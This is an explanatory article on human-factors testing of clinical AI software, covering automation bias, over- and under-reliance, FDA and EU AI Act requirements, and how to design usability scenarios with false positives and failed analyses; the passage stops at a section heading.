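# Human-factors testing of clinical AI output: over-reliance, false positives and failed analyses

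## What "supportive only" means, and the ways reliance goes wrong

Human-factors testing means watching people use a product to find out where they make mistakes. Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that interprets patient data such as scans, heart tracings and eye photographs. Manufacturers sell many of these products on the condition that users treat the output only as support and make the decision themselves. Researchers can test whether clinicians and lay users keep to that condition, especially when the software is wrong. They have borrowed many of their ideas from aviation psychology.

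MammoScreen 4 marks suspected soft-tissue lesions and calcifications on screening mammograms and gives them suspicion scores, which the radiologist sees while she reads. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) file on the product, which Innolitics reproduces online, physicians should not base patient management decisions solely on the program's analysis. If the program marks normal, overlapping tissue as a lesion, the radiologist should therefore inspect the spot, compare it with the other views and with earlier images, and dismiss the mark. If she instead recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, the recall is her decision, even though the false mark was the software's error.

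### Support, triage and autonomous diagnosis

Supportive, or adjunctive, use means that the user treats an automated finding as one input beside other evidence and makes the decision. The US regulation *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) makes the same distinction, with the software providing information and the clinical user deciding. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a clinician who forms her own hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one item of evidence, and checks any disagreement. At the other extreme, the output anchors her judgment and she settles disagreements by deferring to it. The review proposes these patterns as ends of a continuum, not as observed types of clinician. A program like MammoScreen 4 probably makes it harder to form hypotheses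 independently, since its marks are available while the radiologist is still reaching a view.

Triage software has a narrower job. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists it as an image-processing device that helps prioritize time-sensitive scans for review. One such product, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, looks for several kinds of bleeding in and around the brain. According to its FDA clearance form, it sends a result for the whole study to the system that manages the worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a wrong or missing flag mainly causes delay, which can be serious for a patient with a brain hemorrhage. A radiologist can also misuse the product by taking the absence of a flag to mean that the scan is negative.

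Autonomous software gives the diagnosis itself. Sánchez describes a trial in which such a system screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic eye disease using images of the retina, with no specialist rereading the images at the point of care. It flagged 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Users can still make mistakes, such as in taking the photographs or acting on the result.

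### What the software can return, and what the user can get wrong

A diagnostic product can return a finding, no finding, or no result. When there is no result, the product shows a failed-analysis output, a message such as "unable to analyze", "unreadable", "ungradable" or "inconclusive". According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, IDx-DR, an autonomous product for diabetic eye disease, produced a result for 95.18% of final submissions in version 2.3 and 96.35% in version 2.0, so about 4% to 5% had no result.

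Setting the outputs against the truth gives six situations, and the user can go wrong in every one of them.

| Output | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | True positive. The user errs by rejecting it (under-reliance). | False positive. The user errs by acting on it (commission error, a form of over-reliance). |
| No finding | False negative. The user errs by missing the disease because the software did not report it (omission error, a form of over-reliance). | True negative. The user errs by rejecting it and pursuing a disease that is not there (under-reliance). |
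| No result | The user errs by taking the message for an all-clear, or by taking no further step. | The user errs by taking the message for a sign of disease. |

The table classifies decisions against the correct answer, which the user does not know when deciding. A radiologist who orders a biopsy of an ambiguous lesion may be acting sensibly even if the lesion turns out to be benign. One scan can also belong in two cells, as when the software marks normal tissue in one breast and misses a cancer in the other.

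Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Neither term fits the bottom row well, because a failed analysis gives the user nothing to follow or reject. Some human-factors researchers use "reliance" only for refraining from action while a system is silent, and "compliance" for acting when it signals. Others use "reliance" for both.

A commission error means acting on a wrong automated finding, and electrocardiograms provide a clinical example. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary antiarrhythmic drugs and anticoagulants as a result.

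Omission errors are harder to notice. If a radiologist misses a cancer because the software didn't mark it, nobody may realize until the patient returns with symptoms. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are most inclined to accept the software's guidance when it advises that a case is normal.

Under-reliance is harder to identify. Sánchez reports a randomized trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have scored lower than the model because they dismissed its correct suggestions, but also because they asked it poor questions or hardly consulted it. The three scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

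Rejecting an output is often right, and how often depends on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the system's positive findings that are true. If 60 of 10,000 women screened have breast cancer, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 54 of the women with cancer and 994 of the 9,940 without it. Its PPV would be 54 / 1,048, or about 5%. A radiologist using this program would have to dismiss about 19 of every 20 flags while still checking each one carefully.

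### Where the concept came from

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on automated cockpits and industrial control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is over-reliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions, from disuse, which is the neglect of automation that could help. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who remain responsible for it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, noted that operators often under-use some aids and over-rely on others.

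The psychologist Linda Skitka and her collaborators at NASA studied the first kind of failure, which they called automation bias. People show this bias when they follow automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight simulation. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required a response. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

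Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct information was on their screen.

The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Afterward, every one of them correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate, and on average they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Blind faith in the aid therefore does not explain their errors. The participants were students earning course credit in a task with nothing at stake, so we can infer little about pilots or physicians from the error rates themselves.

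### Knowing that the output is only support

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues found a similar gap between instruction and behavior in a medical task. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Each list of medicines contained one drug that the patient should not have received. In some scenarios the system correctly flagged that drug, in others it missed it and flagged a safe drug instead, and in the control scenarios it gave no alerts. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check against a drug reference built into the system.

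After a false alert, the students withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when the system gave no alerts. They missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios when the system failed to flag it, compared with 49.1% in the control. Correct alerts helped a great deal. The students overrode them and prescribed the dangerous drug in only 8.3% of scenarios, which is a fairly modest rate of under-reliance.

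The commission result is easier to interpret than the omission result. Each faulty scenario combined a false alert with a missed error, so students who had just dealt with the alert may have felt they had finished checking. That distraction, rather than the lack of an alert for the missed error, could explain some of the rise in omission errors from 49.1% to 77.8%. Withholding a drug was also an easy choice in a simulation where no patient would go untreated, and few of the students had any training in electronic prescribing. Even so, the students had a standing instruction to verify and could open a reference with one click, and they still followed the system in most of the faulty scenarios.

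The central difficulty for any product whose safety depends on supportive use is that a user can understand that the output is only supportive, say so when asked, and follow it anyway. Asking users afterward how they reached a decision does not solve this, because they may misremember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights with automation failures and found that the pilots were likely to "remember", wrongly, that expected cues had been present. A radiologist may likewise believe, mistakenly, that she checked a marked area against the earlier images.

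Checking the output does not guarantee a correct decision either. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". For this reason Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". It implies that the cause is too much trust, and so encourages remedies such as more training, which do not address every way an aid can lead people into error. The objection is fair, and the term is safest as a description of cases where the output was wrong and the user followed it.

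*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that European device law uses the manufacturer's declared purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it, although the software's influence on clinicians depends on how they use it. A manufacturer can describe a product as only advisory even if most of its users do what it recommends.

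### Two kinds of test

Someone has to observe what users do, because neither the label nor the user's own account is enough to establish whether the output is used only as support. There are two quite different tests for this.

The human factors validation test comes late in development. Representative users perform critical tasks with the final interface while observers look for use errors. A task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm. With the mammography program, inspecting a marked area before acting on it might qualify. The users need not be specialists. Innolitics (2022) lists a human factors study with novice operators for a retinal screening product from Aeye Health.

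Validation tests use small samples because their purpose is to find dangerous errors and learn why they happen. If one user in ten would make a particular error, a test with 15 participants has a 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, chance of showing it at least once. That is a good chance of finding a common problem, but the same test gives only a rough estimate of how often an error occurs. If none of the 15 makes the error, the true rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

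A reader study estimates how often clinicians are right with and without the AI output. They interpret a set of cases both ways, and researchers score their interpretations against a reference answer, such as a biopsy result. The US rule on lesion software (eCFR) requires manufacturers to show that the device improves reader performance, and it lists sensitivity and specificity among the suitable measures. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, recommends both a reader study and a stand-alone test of the software for this kind of product.

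However, an aid can improve average performance even when people over-rely on it a good deal. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 and those without it to 83.68, even though the aided group did far worse on the six events that the aid failed to announce. The totals correctly show that the aid was useful, but not that it made people less watchful. Researchers can miss over-reliance in a reader study too, unless they include enough discordant cases, in which the AI output conflicts with the correct answer or with the other evidence shown, and score those cases separately.

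## What regulators ask manufacturers to show

US law requires manufacturers of most diagnostic software to include usability in the design and to validate the design before release. Most of the detail about user testing is in FDA guidance, which manufacturers do not have to follow. FDA can also set binding conditions for a single type of product. For example, manufacturers of heart-rhythm software sold directly to consumers must test whether users understand the results. The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, but its requirements for medical devices do not apply yet.

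### The binding rule on design

FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, with class III carrying the highest risk. Under eCFR's *§ 820.10 Requirements for a quality management system*, manufacturers of class II devices, class III devices and class I devices automated with software must follow the design and development clause of ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. If a manufacturer fails to comply, the device is legally considered "adulterated", and FDA can act against both the device and the people responsible.

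The current version of the rule took effect on February 2, 2026. According to Tartal's FDA presentation, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, under this clause the manufacturer must write down usability requirements that suit the intended use, along with requirements for function, performance and safety. Each requirement must be unambiguous and verifiable. In Tartal's example, the manufacturer turns the requirement that a device be "portable" into a weight of 3 lb ± 1 lb. Before release, the manufacturer must validate representative units to show that the product meets its intended use.

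"Supportive use" is as vague as "portable" and must also be translated into specific requirements. A manufacturer could require that the manual describe the output as supportive. It could verify this by reading the manual, and the product would pass even if every radiologist accepted every mark. If it instead required that radiologists dismiss at least 90% of false marks on normal tissue, it would have to test radiologists. The clause requires manufacturers to set usability requirements but lets them choose the content, so a company can comply without measuring over-reliance.

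### From use errors to critical tasks

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), FDA recommends that manufacturers identify the hazards of using a product, reduce them, and then test whether the final interface is safe. FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision updated definitions and moved the advice on submissions to another document, but left the process largely unchanged.

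The main working document is the use-related risk analysis, a table in which the manufacturer lists every user task, the errors people could make in it, the harm that could follow and the measures that reduce the risk. For a mammography program, some of the rows might look like this:

| User task | Possible use error | Potential harm | Risk control | Check on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a marked area | Recalling the woman because of the mark alone | Needless imaging or biopsy | Earlier images open beside the mark | Simulated reading with a false mark |
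| Search the unmarked tissue | Stopping after dealing with the marks | Missed cancer | Reminder to complete the search | Simulated reading with a cancer that the program misses |
| Respond to a failed analysis | Taking the message for an all-clear | Missed cancer | Message that tells the radiologist to read without the program | Simulated reading with no result |

The manufacturer then decides which tasks are critical. FDA recommends judging this by the severity of the harm, not its probability, because people's errors are very hard to predict before anyone has watched them use the product. Missing a cancer is clearly serious, but a needless recall is harder to classify. FDA's 2016 definition of a critical task counts compromised medical care as harm, but a 2022 draft of its guidance on submissions describes a serious injury as one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment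 to prevent permanent damage. A manufacturer could argue that a few extra images don't meet that description. Inspecting a marked area might then no longer count as a critical task, and the final test might not cover commission errors.

FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that the manufacturer did not expect, that produces a result the user did not expect, and that did or could cause harm. The definition excludes results caused solely by device failure. A false mark by the software is therefore not a use error, but recalling a woman because of it can be, since the manufacturer expected the radiologist to check the mark. If the marked tissue looks so much like cancer that any careful radiologist would recall her, the fault is probably the software's alone.

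FDA recommends that manufacturers evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse as far as possible. Automation bias can lead users to skip the check despite the instructions, and this behavior is now easy to foresee. It rarely fits FDA's category of "abnormal use", which the 2026 revision describes as a conscious, deliberate violation that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. Lyell's medical students, for example, did not set out to defy the instruction to verify.

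The method also covers users' judgment. In FDA's example of a home blood glucose meter, the tasks range from inserting the test strip to interpreting the value and deciding what to do next. A manufacturer that tested only whether users could operate the buttons would omit the last two tasks.

### Why a label is a weak safeguard

FDA ranks ways to control a risk. Design changes that prevent the error or make it less likely come first, followed by protective measures such as interlocks and warning screens. Written information and training come last because labels may not be at hand when users need them and people forget their training.

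On this ranking, a statement in the manual that the output is only supportive is among the weakest controls. The Lyell and Skitka experiments are consistent with this, since participants in both followed wrong outputs despite clear instructions. However, the ranking does not fit automation bias perfectly. One of FDA's examples of safe design is to automate functions that people often get wrong when doing them manually. Automation can remove those errors, but it also creates the conditions for over-reliance.

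FDA recommends that manufacturers test whatever controls they choose. The human factors validation test should cover every critical task under realistic conditions and detect problems whether or not users notice their errors. Detecting unnoticed errors is essential for over-reliance, which users often cannot report themselves.

### When FDA expects to see the results

Running a test is separate from sending the results to FDA. A second FDA guidance document covers what human factors information manufacturers should include in a marketing submission, the application to sell a device. Under the 2022 draft, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, a new device with any critical task needed a full report that included validation testing. The final version, issued on May 29, 2026, gives manufacturers more room to argue that they need not submit test data.

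Fiala and Maiorana (2026), members of FDA's human factors team, set out the final scheme in slides for a town hall meeting. The manufacturer works through up to four questions, which FDA labels A to D:

- **A.** Is this a change to an existing device? If not, the manufacturer goes straight to C.
- **B.** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labeling?
- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any?
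- **D.** Given the interface's history and complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls, should the manufacturer submit test data?

The answers lead to one of three categories.

| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer to B is no | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | The answer to C or D is no | A rationale, with descriptions of the users and interface and a summary of known use problems |
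| 3 | The answers to C and D are both yes | A full report with the risk analysis and validation test results |

Question D is the main change from the draft. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists circumstances that weigh toward testing, including novel technology, known use errors with that type of device, recent recalls or complaints traced to use error, and an increase in the severity of possible harm. A manufacturer that modifies a device can submit a rationale instead of new test data if the existing risk controls still work. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* that FDA wants "objective evidence" that the controls still work.

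Question D could suit diagnostic AI poorly. Lenz (2026) reports in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that FDA describes complex interfaces in terms of programming, monitoring, maintenance, and procedures with many steps. By that standard, a program that draws a circle on an image has a simple interface, even though deciding whether to believe the circle can be very difficult. FDA's staff left room for a broader reading. When asked at the town hall to define complexity, Maiorana said that artificial intelligence was among the features that keep changing the word's meaning, and that manufacturers should consider further factors, such as the clinical impact of use (transcript of FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, 2026).

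One of FDA's examples shows a gap in the scheme. A manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the interface unchanged. FDA places this change in category 1, so the submission contains no new human factors test data. FDA would presumably review the new algorithm's accuracy separately. But a new algorithm can make different mistakes, even if the screen looks the same. If it produces more false positives, or more convincing ones, the earlier tests may not predict how well users will reject them.

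Consultants disagree about the practical effect of the 2026 guidance. Strochlic (2026) welcomes it in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance* as formal acceptance of justifications her firm has often used successfully. Lenz points out that manufacturers must now select a human factors category in FDA's electronic submission form, which makes the subject a focus of every review and may lead more companies to run a validation test. In her experience, reviewers expect human factors study results even when a company thinks the guidance excuses it from submitting them. Both could be right, since a manufacturer may have fewer automatic obligations and still face more questions. It is too early to know how the guidance will work in practice, because FDA began applying it on August 1, 2026.

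The category also does not affect how a manufacturer should design or test its product. FDA staff confirmed this at the town hall, and the agency recommends that companies keep their human factors records even when they do not submit them. Lenz thinks inspectors may now look at those records more closely.

### The draft guidance on AI

None of these documents is specifically about AI. FDA addressed AI in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft it published for comment on January 7, 2025. The draft includes a section on validation and an appendix on evaluating usability. It says users must receive the information they need, understand it, interpret it and apply it correctly. In April 2026 FDA still planned to finalize the draft, but even a final version would only be a recommendation.

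Those four verbs describe different achievements. A radiologist receives a suspicion score if it appears where she will see it. She understands it if she knows what the scale means, and interprets it correctly if she weighs it against the images and the patient's history. She applies it correctly if she makes a sound decision about whether to recall the patient. An interviewer can check understanding with a few questions, but checking application requires watching her decide on real or simulated cases. Many of Skitka's students would have made wrong decisions on such cases, although they would all have passed the interview.

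### Binding conditions for one type of product

FDA can go further for a particular type of device by setting special controls, which are legal conditions that every class II device of that type must meet. *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022), for example, sets special controls for over-the-counter electrocardiograph (ECG) software, which people can use without a clinician to record and analyze their heart rhythm.

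Over-the-counter electrocardiograph software can provide information for identifying irregular heart rhythms, but it "is not intended to provide a diagnosis", according to the regulation's text in Innolitics' *Electrocardiograph Software For Over-The-Counter Use*. Manufacturers must test its clinical performance under the conditions in which people will use it and check the detection algorithm against recordings classified by experts. Human factors testing must show that users can correctly interpret the output and understand when to seek medical care, according to the rule's summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*.

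A manufacturer of this software cannot skip that test by arguing that the interface is simple. The ECG rule applies even though FDA's staff said at the town hall that the agency does not require human factors processes for any specific device "per definition". The staff were discussing general guidance, in which FDA also states that manufacturers must follow device-specific requirements.

The test still mainly measures comprehension. A user who reads "possible atrial fibrillation", knows that this is not a diagnosis and arranges to see a doctor has done everything the rule requires, even if the finding is false. That seems reasonable for a lay user, who usually has little other evidence for judging the result. Radiologists have more evidence and more responsibility, but the binding rule on lesion-detection software, described earlier, concerns their overall performance. A product could meet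 either rule without anyone counting how often users follow its output when it is wrong.

### Decision support that is not a device

In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support functions from the legal definition of a medical device, so they are not regulated as devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how FDA interprets the exclusion. The agency's existing policies still cover software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

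To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

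The fourth criterion comes close to making supportive use a legal condition of the exclusion. A mammography program cannot qualify, however well it explains its results, because software that analyzes images fails the first criterion. The exclusion matters more for a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's record and a published guideline.

FDA used to deal with automation bias and time-critical decisions under the third criterion, because it considered that urgent, specific outputs do more than support a professional's judgment. In January 2026 it moved them to the fourth, which requires that the professional be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently. Law firms disagree about how far this loosened oversight. The result may be much the same for an alert that requires action within minutes, because the doctor may not have time to review the reasoning.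 Software whose reasoning is quick to check has a better chance of qualifying than before.

The criterion depends on what the manufacturer intends and what the software makes available. It does not require evidence that professionals carry out the review.

### Europe and the international standard

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The manufacturer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

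This is a legal duty, whereas FDA's documents on human factors are advice. But the duty concerns awareness, which did not protect the participants in the earlier experiments, and the article does not require a test of whether users resist wrong outputs. A manufacturer might try to meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual and a training module, the kind of control that FDA ranks last. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

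Manufacturers that sell in several markets can organize their work around IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. It separates formative evaluation, which designers repeat during development to find weaknesses, from summative evaluation of the finished interface, which corresponds to FDA's human factors validation test. Several definitions in FDA's 2022 draft come from the standard, and Research Collective reports that the August 2026 revision also brought the older guidance closer to the standard.

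IEC 62366-1 describes a process for meeting usability requirements, but it is voluntary in the United States. The binding quality rule incorporates ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to define usability requirements, but does not incorporate IEC 62366-1. The process can cover over-reliance if the manufacturer lists it as a possible use error and includes wrong outputs in the evaluation. IEC 62366-1 does not set an acceptable rate of over-reliance, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify one.

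## How a usability study tests for over-reliance

To find out whether users follow wrong output, a manufacturer has to run a validation test that includes patients for whom the software is wrong or gives no result, and participants must be able to discover the problem from other evidence. If the software works perfectly throughout the test, participants who check every result will look the same as those who accept every result.

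One hypothetical example is a program that helps family physicians screen for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle that can cause fainting and sudden death. The program analyzes an electrocardiogram (ECG) and displays "condition suspected", "condition not likely" or "unable to analyze". FDA's draft guidance on AI describes a similar fictional ECG program, which also has three outputs, covers only patients over 22 and does not replace the physician's judgment.

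If the invented program were as accurate as FDA's fictional one (87% sensitivity and 83% specificity), only about 5% of its positive results would be correct in a family practice where 1% of patients had the disease. Users would often see false positives, so the usability test needs to include one.

### Turning over-reliance into tasks

An observer cannot watch a physician "rely appropriately". The company first has to break that down into things a physician does or fails to do, using its use-related risk analysis. For the invented program, the analysis might produce three critical tasks:

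- Compare the result with the patient's symptoms and record before acting on it. A physician who trusts a false positive might prescribe a beta blocker, a heart drug that can provoke a severe attack in someone with asthma. A physician who trusts a false negative might send home a patient at risk of sudden death.
- Assess the patient without the program when it returns no result.
- Disregard the result if the patient is outside the group for which the company validated the program.

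In *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, Henry and Forton (2026) advise manufacturers to look for both over-reliance and under-reliance at this stage. FDA suggests searching complaint files and its public database of device incidents for errors people have made with similar products.

A practical guide from 2026 offers a longer list of things to look for. TU Dresden (2026) announced the guide, *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which Rebecca Mathias, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI. They reviewed usability standards, regulatory guidance and research on AI in healthcare, and consulted experts. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*, they identified seven risks:

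1. Users misunderstand the output, partly because they cannot see how the system reached it.
2. Users trust the system too much or too little.
3. Users adopt its recommendations uncritically (automation bias).
4. Users lose skills that they no longer practice.
5. The technology causes stress.
6. Users gradually extend the system to patients or purposes for which the manufacturer did not design it ("indication creep").
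7. Users make errors because the system has changed or has several operating modes.

The guide recommends that manufacturers define the system's users and setting, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the software. It also recommends giving users a safe way to continue when the system fails, and watching for over-reliance after the product goes on sale. For the ECG program, this advice supports testing an "unable to analyze" result and a patient outside the validated group. The guide is based on existing literature and expert opinion. Trials on actual devices are still planned, so there is no evidence yet that following the guide's recommendations reduces errors.

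### Choosing the participants

FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if their members do different tasks with the product, or differ in ways likely to affect how they use it. If technicians record the ECG and physicians interpret the result, the company should test at least 15 of each, or 30 people in total. Participants should not be company employees, and for a US submission they should normally live in the United States, because clinical practice varies between countries.

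Within each group, the company should recruit people with a range of experience, because experience can affect how they respond to advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart and a screen showing treatment advice from a fictitious AI system. Those with less than five years' experience asked for a second opinion more often than more experienced physicians (70% against 28%).

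Participants should also receive roughly the training that real users will get. FDA recommends a gap between training and testing, an hour in some cases and a day or more in others, because people forget. If a trainer tells physicians that the output is only supportive and they see their first patient two minutes later, the test will probably overstate how well the training works.

### Writing the scenarios

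A company cannot test every output its software might produce. Davis, Forton and Henry (2026), in *Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar*, recommend sorting outputs into categories and testing representative examples of each, as manufacturers already do with alarms. For the invented ECG program, six patients cover the main categories.

| Scenario | Patient and output | Expected action | Failure |
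|---|---|---|---|
| Correct positive | A 48-year-old woman has a heart murmur and gets breathless on stairs. "Condition suspected." | Refer her for a heart ultrasound and explain that the condition is not confirmed. | Dismiss the result, or tell her that she has the condition. |
| Correct negative | A 35-year-old man has a sore rib after a fall, a normal examination and no family history. "Condition not likely." | Examine him, take a history and order no heart tests. | Order an ultrasound anyway, or skip the examination because of the result. |
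| False positive contradicted by the record | A 52-year-old man with asthma has no heart symptoms. An ultrasound three weeks ago showed normal heart muscle. "Condition suspected." | Find the ultrasound report and do not diagnose or treat the condition. | Record the diagnosis, or prescribe a beta blocker. |
| False negative with clear symptoms | A 29-year-old man fainted while running. His brother died suddenly at 31. "Condition not likely." | Refer him urgently and tell him to avoid hard exercise until then. | Reassure him and send him home. |
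| Failed analysis | A 60-year-old woman has chest pain and dizzy spells when walking uphill. "Unable to analyze." | Repeat the recording. If it fails again, assess and refer her without the program. | Treat the message as an all-clear or as a sign of disease, or take no further step. |
| Outside the intended population | A 16-year-old girl needs a medical form for her football club. Her father has the condition. "Condition not likely." | Disregard the result and refer her because of her family history. | Sign the form because of the result. |

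The two correct results help show whether a physician is judging each output or simply distrusting the program. A physician who distrusted it completely would correctly leave the man with asthma untreated and refer the runner, but she would also dismiss the correct finding in the breathless woman. Festor and colleagues also included both safe and unsafe advice. Their physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they were distinguishing between the two.

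The woman with the failed analysis has symptoms because, if she were perfectly healthy, a physician who took "unable to analyze" for an all-clear would do no visible harm. FDA also warns in its AI draft that recordings a program rejects as low quality may come from patients who are difficult to diagnose. Neither Festor and colleagues nor the vignette study described below included a case in which the system returned no result.

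Each scenario also needs a correct answer that participants can reach from the evidence they are given. Otherwise, the study counts the software's mistake against people who had no way to detect it. Three doctors on Festor's team wrote the intensive care cases and tested them on colleagues, who agreed with the team's safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time, according to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The ECG company could ask several cardiologists and family physicians to decide on the six patients without seeing the program's output, then rewrite any case on which they disagree.

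### Fixing the pass criteria

FDA recommends that manufacturers define success on each task before testing begins. For the man with asthma, prescribing a beta blocker is clearly a failure, and reading the ultrasound report and leaving him untreated is clearly a success. It is harder to judge a physician who orders a second ultrasound "to be safe", because the order is harmless in itself but she may have placed it only because of the flag. The company might count the order as a failure if she never opened the earlier report and as a success if she read the report and gave a reason for doubting it. If the company waits until it has seen the results to decide, it will be tempted to choose whichever rule makes the product look safer.

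Observers can record more than pass or fail. *Measuring FVIII Activity and Thrombin Generation Simultaneously*, a usability study of a blood-testing device for hemophilia, uses three grades: "as intended", "as intended with difficulty" and "not as intended". The middle grade covers participants who succeed without help but hesitate or need several attempts. FDA also recommends recording "close calls", in which a participant makes an error but corrects it before it can cause harm. A physician who writes the beta blocker prescription but tears it up after noticing the ultrasound report would pass with a close call.

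These criteria apply to each participant. FDA advises against using a numerical threshold to decide whether the product as a whole is safe enough. *Exploring Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System for Cancer Care* describes a compatible approach. Its researchers expected every participant to complete safety-related activities and treated any completion rate below 100% as a reason to investigate. Under that rule, they would investigate if even one physician sent the runner home.

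### Running the session without giving hints

The moderator gives the physician a card that reads "See this patient and decide what to do next", and then does not intervene. The physician can question an actor playing the patient, open the record and run the ECG program. She can consult the manual if real users would have it, but nobody tells her to. Observers note which documents she opens and what she orders.

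Designers often ask people to think aloud while trying an early prototype. FDA considers this unacceptable in a validation test because people do not normally work that way. It would be especially misleading in a test for over-reliance, because a physician who has to explain why she is prescribing a beta blocker may realize as she speaks that she has not checked the record.

Small differences in wording can have the same effect. Asking the physician to "decide whether you agree with the AI" suggests that they might disagree, whereas asking them to "decide what to do next" does not. Questions between cases also give hints. If the moderator asks about the ultrasound report after the man with asthma leaves, the physician will search the next patient's record more carefully. FDA therefore recommends holding the interview after all the scenarios.

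Festor's experiment contained several such cues. The researchers told the physicians that nobody had yet evaluated the AI system prospectively (on new patients as they came in). After every recommendation, they asked whether the physician would stop the system if it were about to give the treatment automatically. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which the researchers acknowledge could have made physicians more likely to stop them. These choices suited the research questions, but physicians in an ordinary ward would probably stop fewer than 83% of unsafe recommendations, especially when the error was less obvious.

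Physicians may also guess the purpose of the test from the proportion of problem cases. Four of the six ECG patients have an output that is wrong, missing or not applicable, so by the third or fourth patient a physician is likely to suspect that the company is trying to catch her out. Festor and colleagues gave every participant safe advice in the first case, to establish some trust, and unsafe advice in only two of the six cases. The ECG company could add 14 routine patients with correct results, so that four cases in 20 were problems. At seven minutes per patient, the time Festor's team allowed, the session would last 2 hours and 20 minutes. Alternatively, each physician could see one problem case among a few routine ones, but the company would then need 60 physicians for 15 to see each problem.

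Expectations can also make participants less careful. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a participant does not check an expiration date because he assumes that nobody would give him expired supplies in a test. A physician might likewise accept a false positive because she trusts the organizers to provide software that works. FDA calls such errors "test artifacts" and lets manufacturers set them aside if the interview supports that explanation. A company could easily abuse this, since almost any case of over-reliance looks like misplaced trust in the organizers. As a safeguard, FDA treats a large number of artifacts as a sign that the test was unrealistic, and the company may have to repeat it.

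### What participants know, do and say afterward

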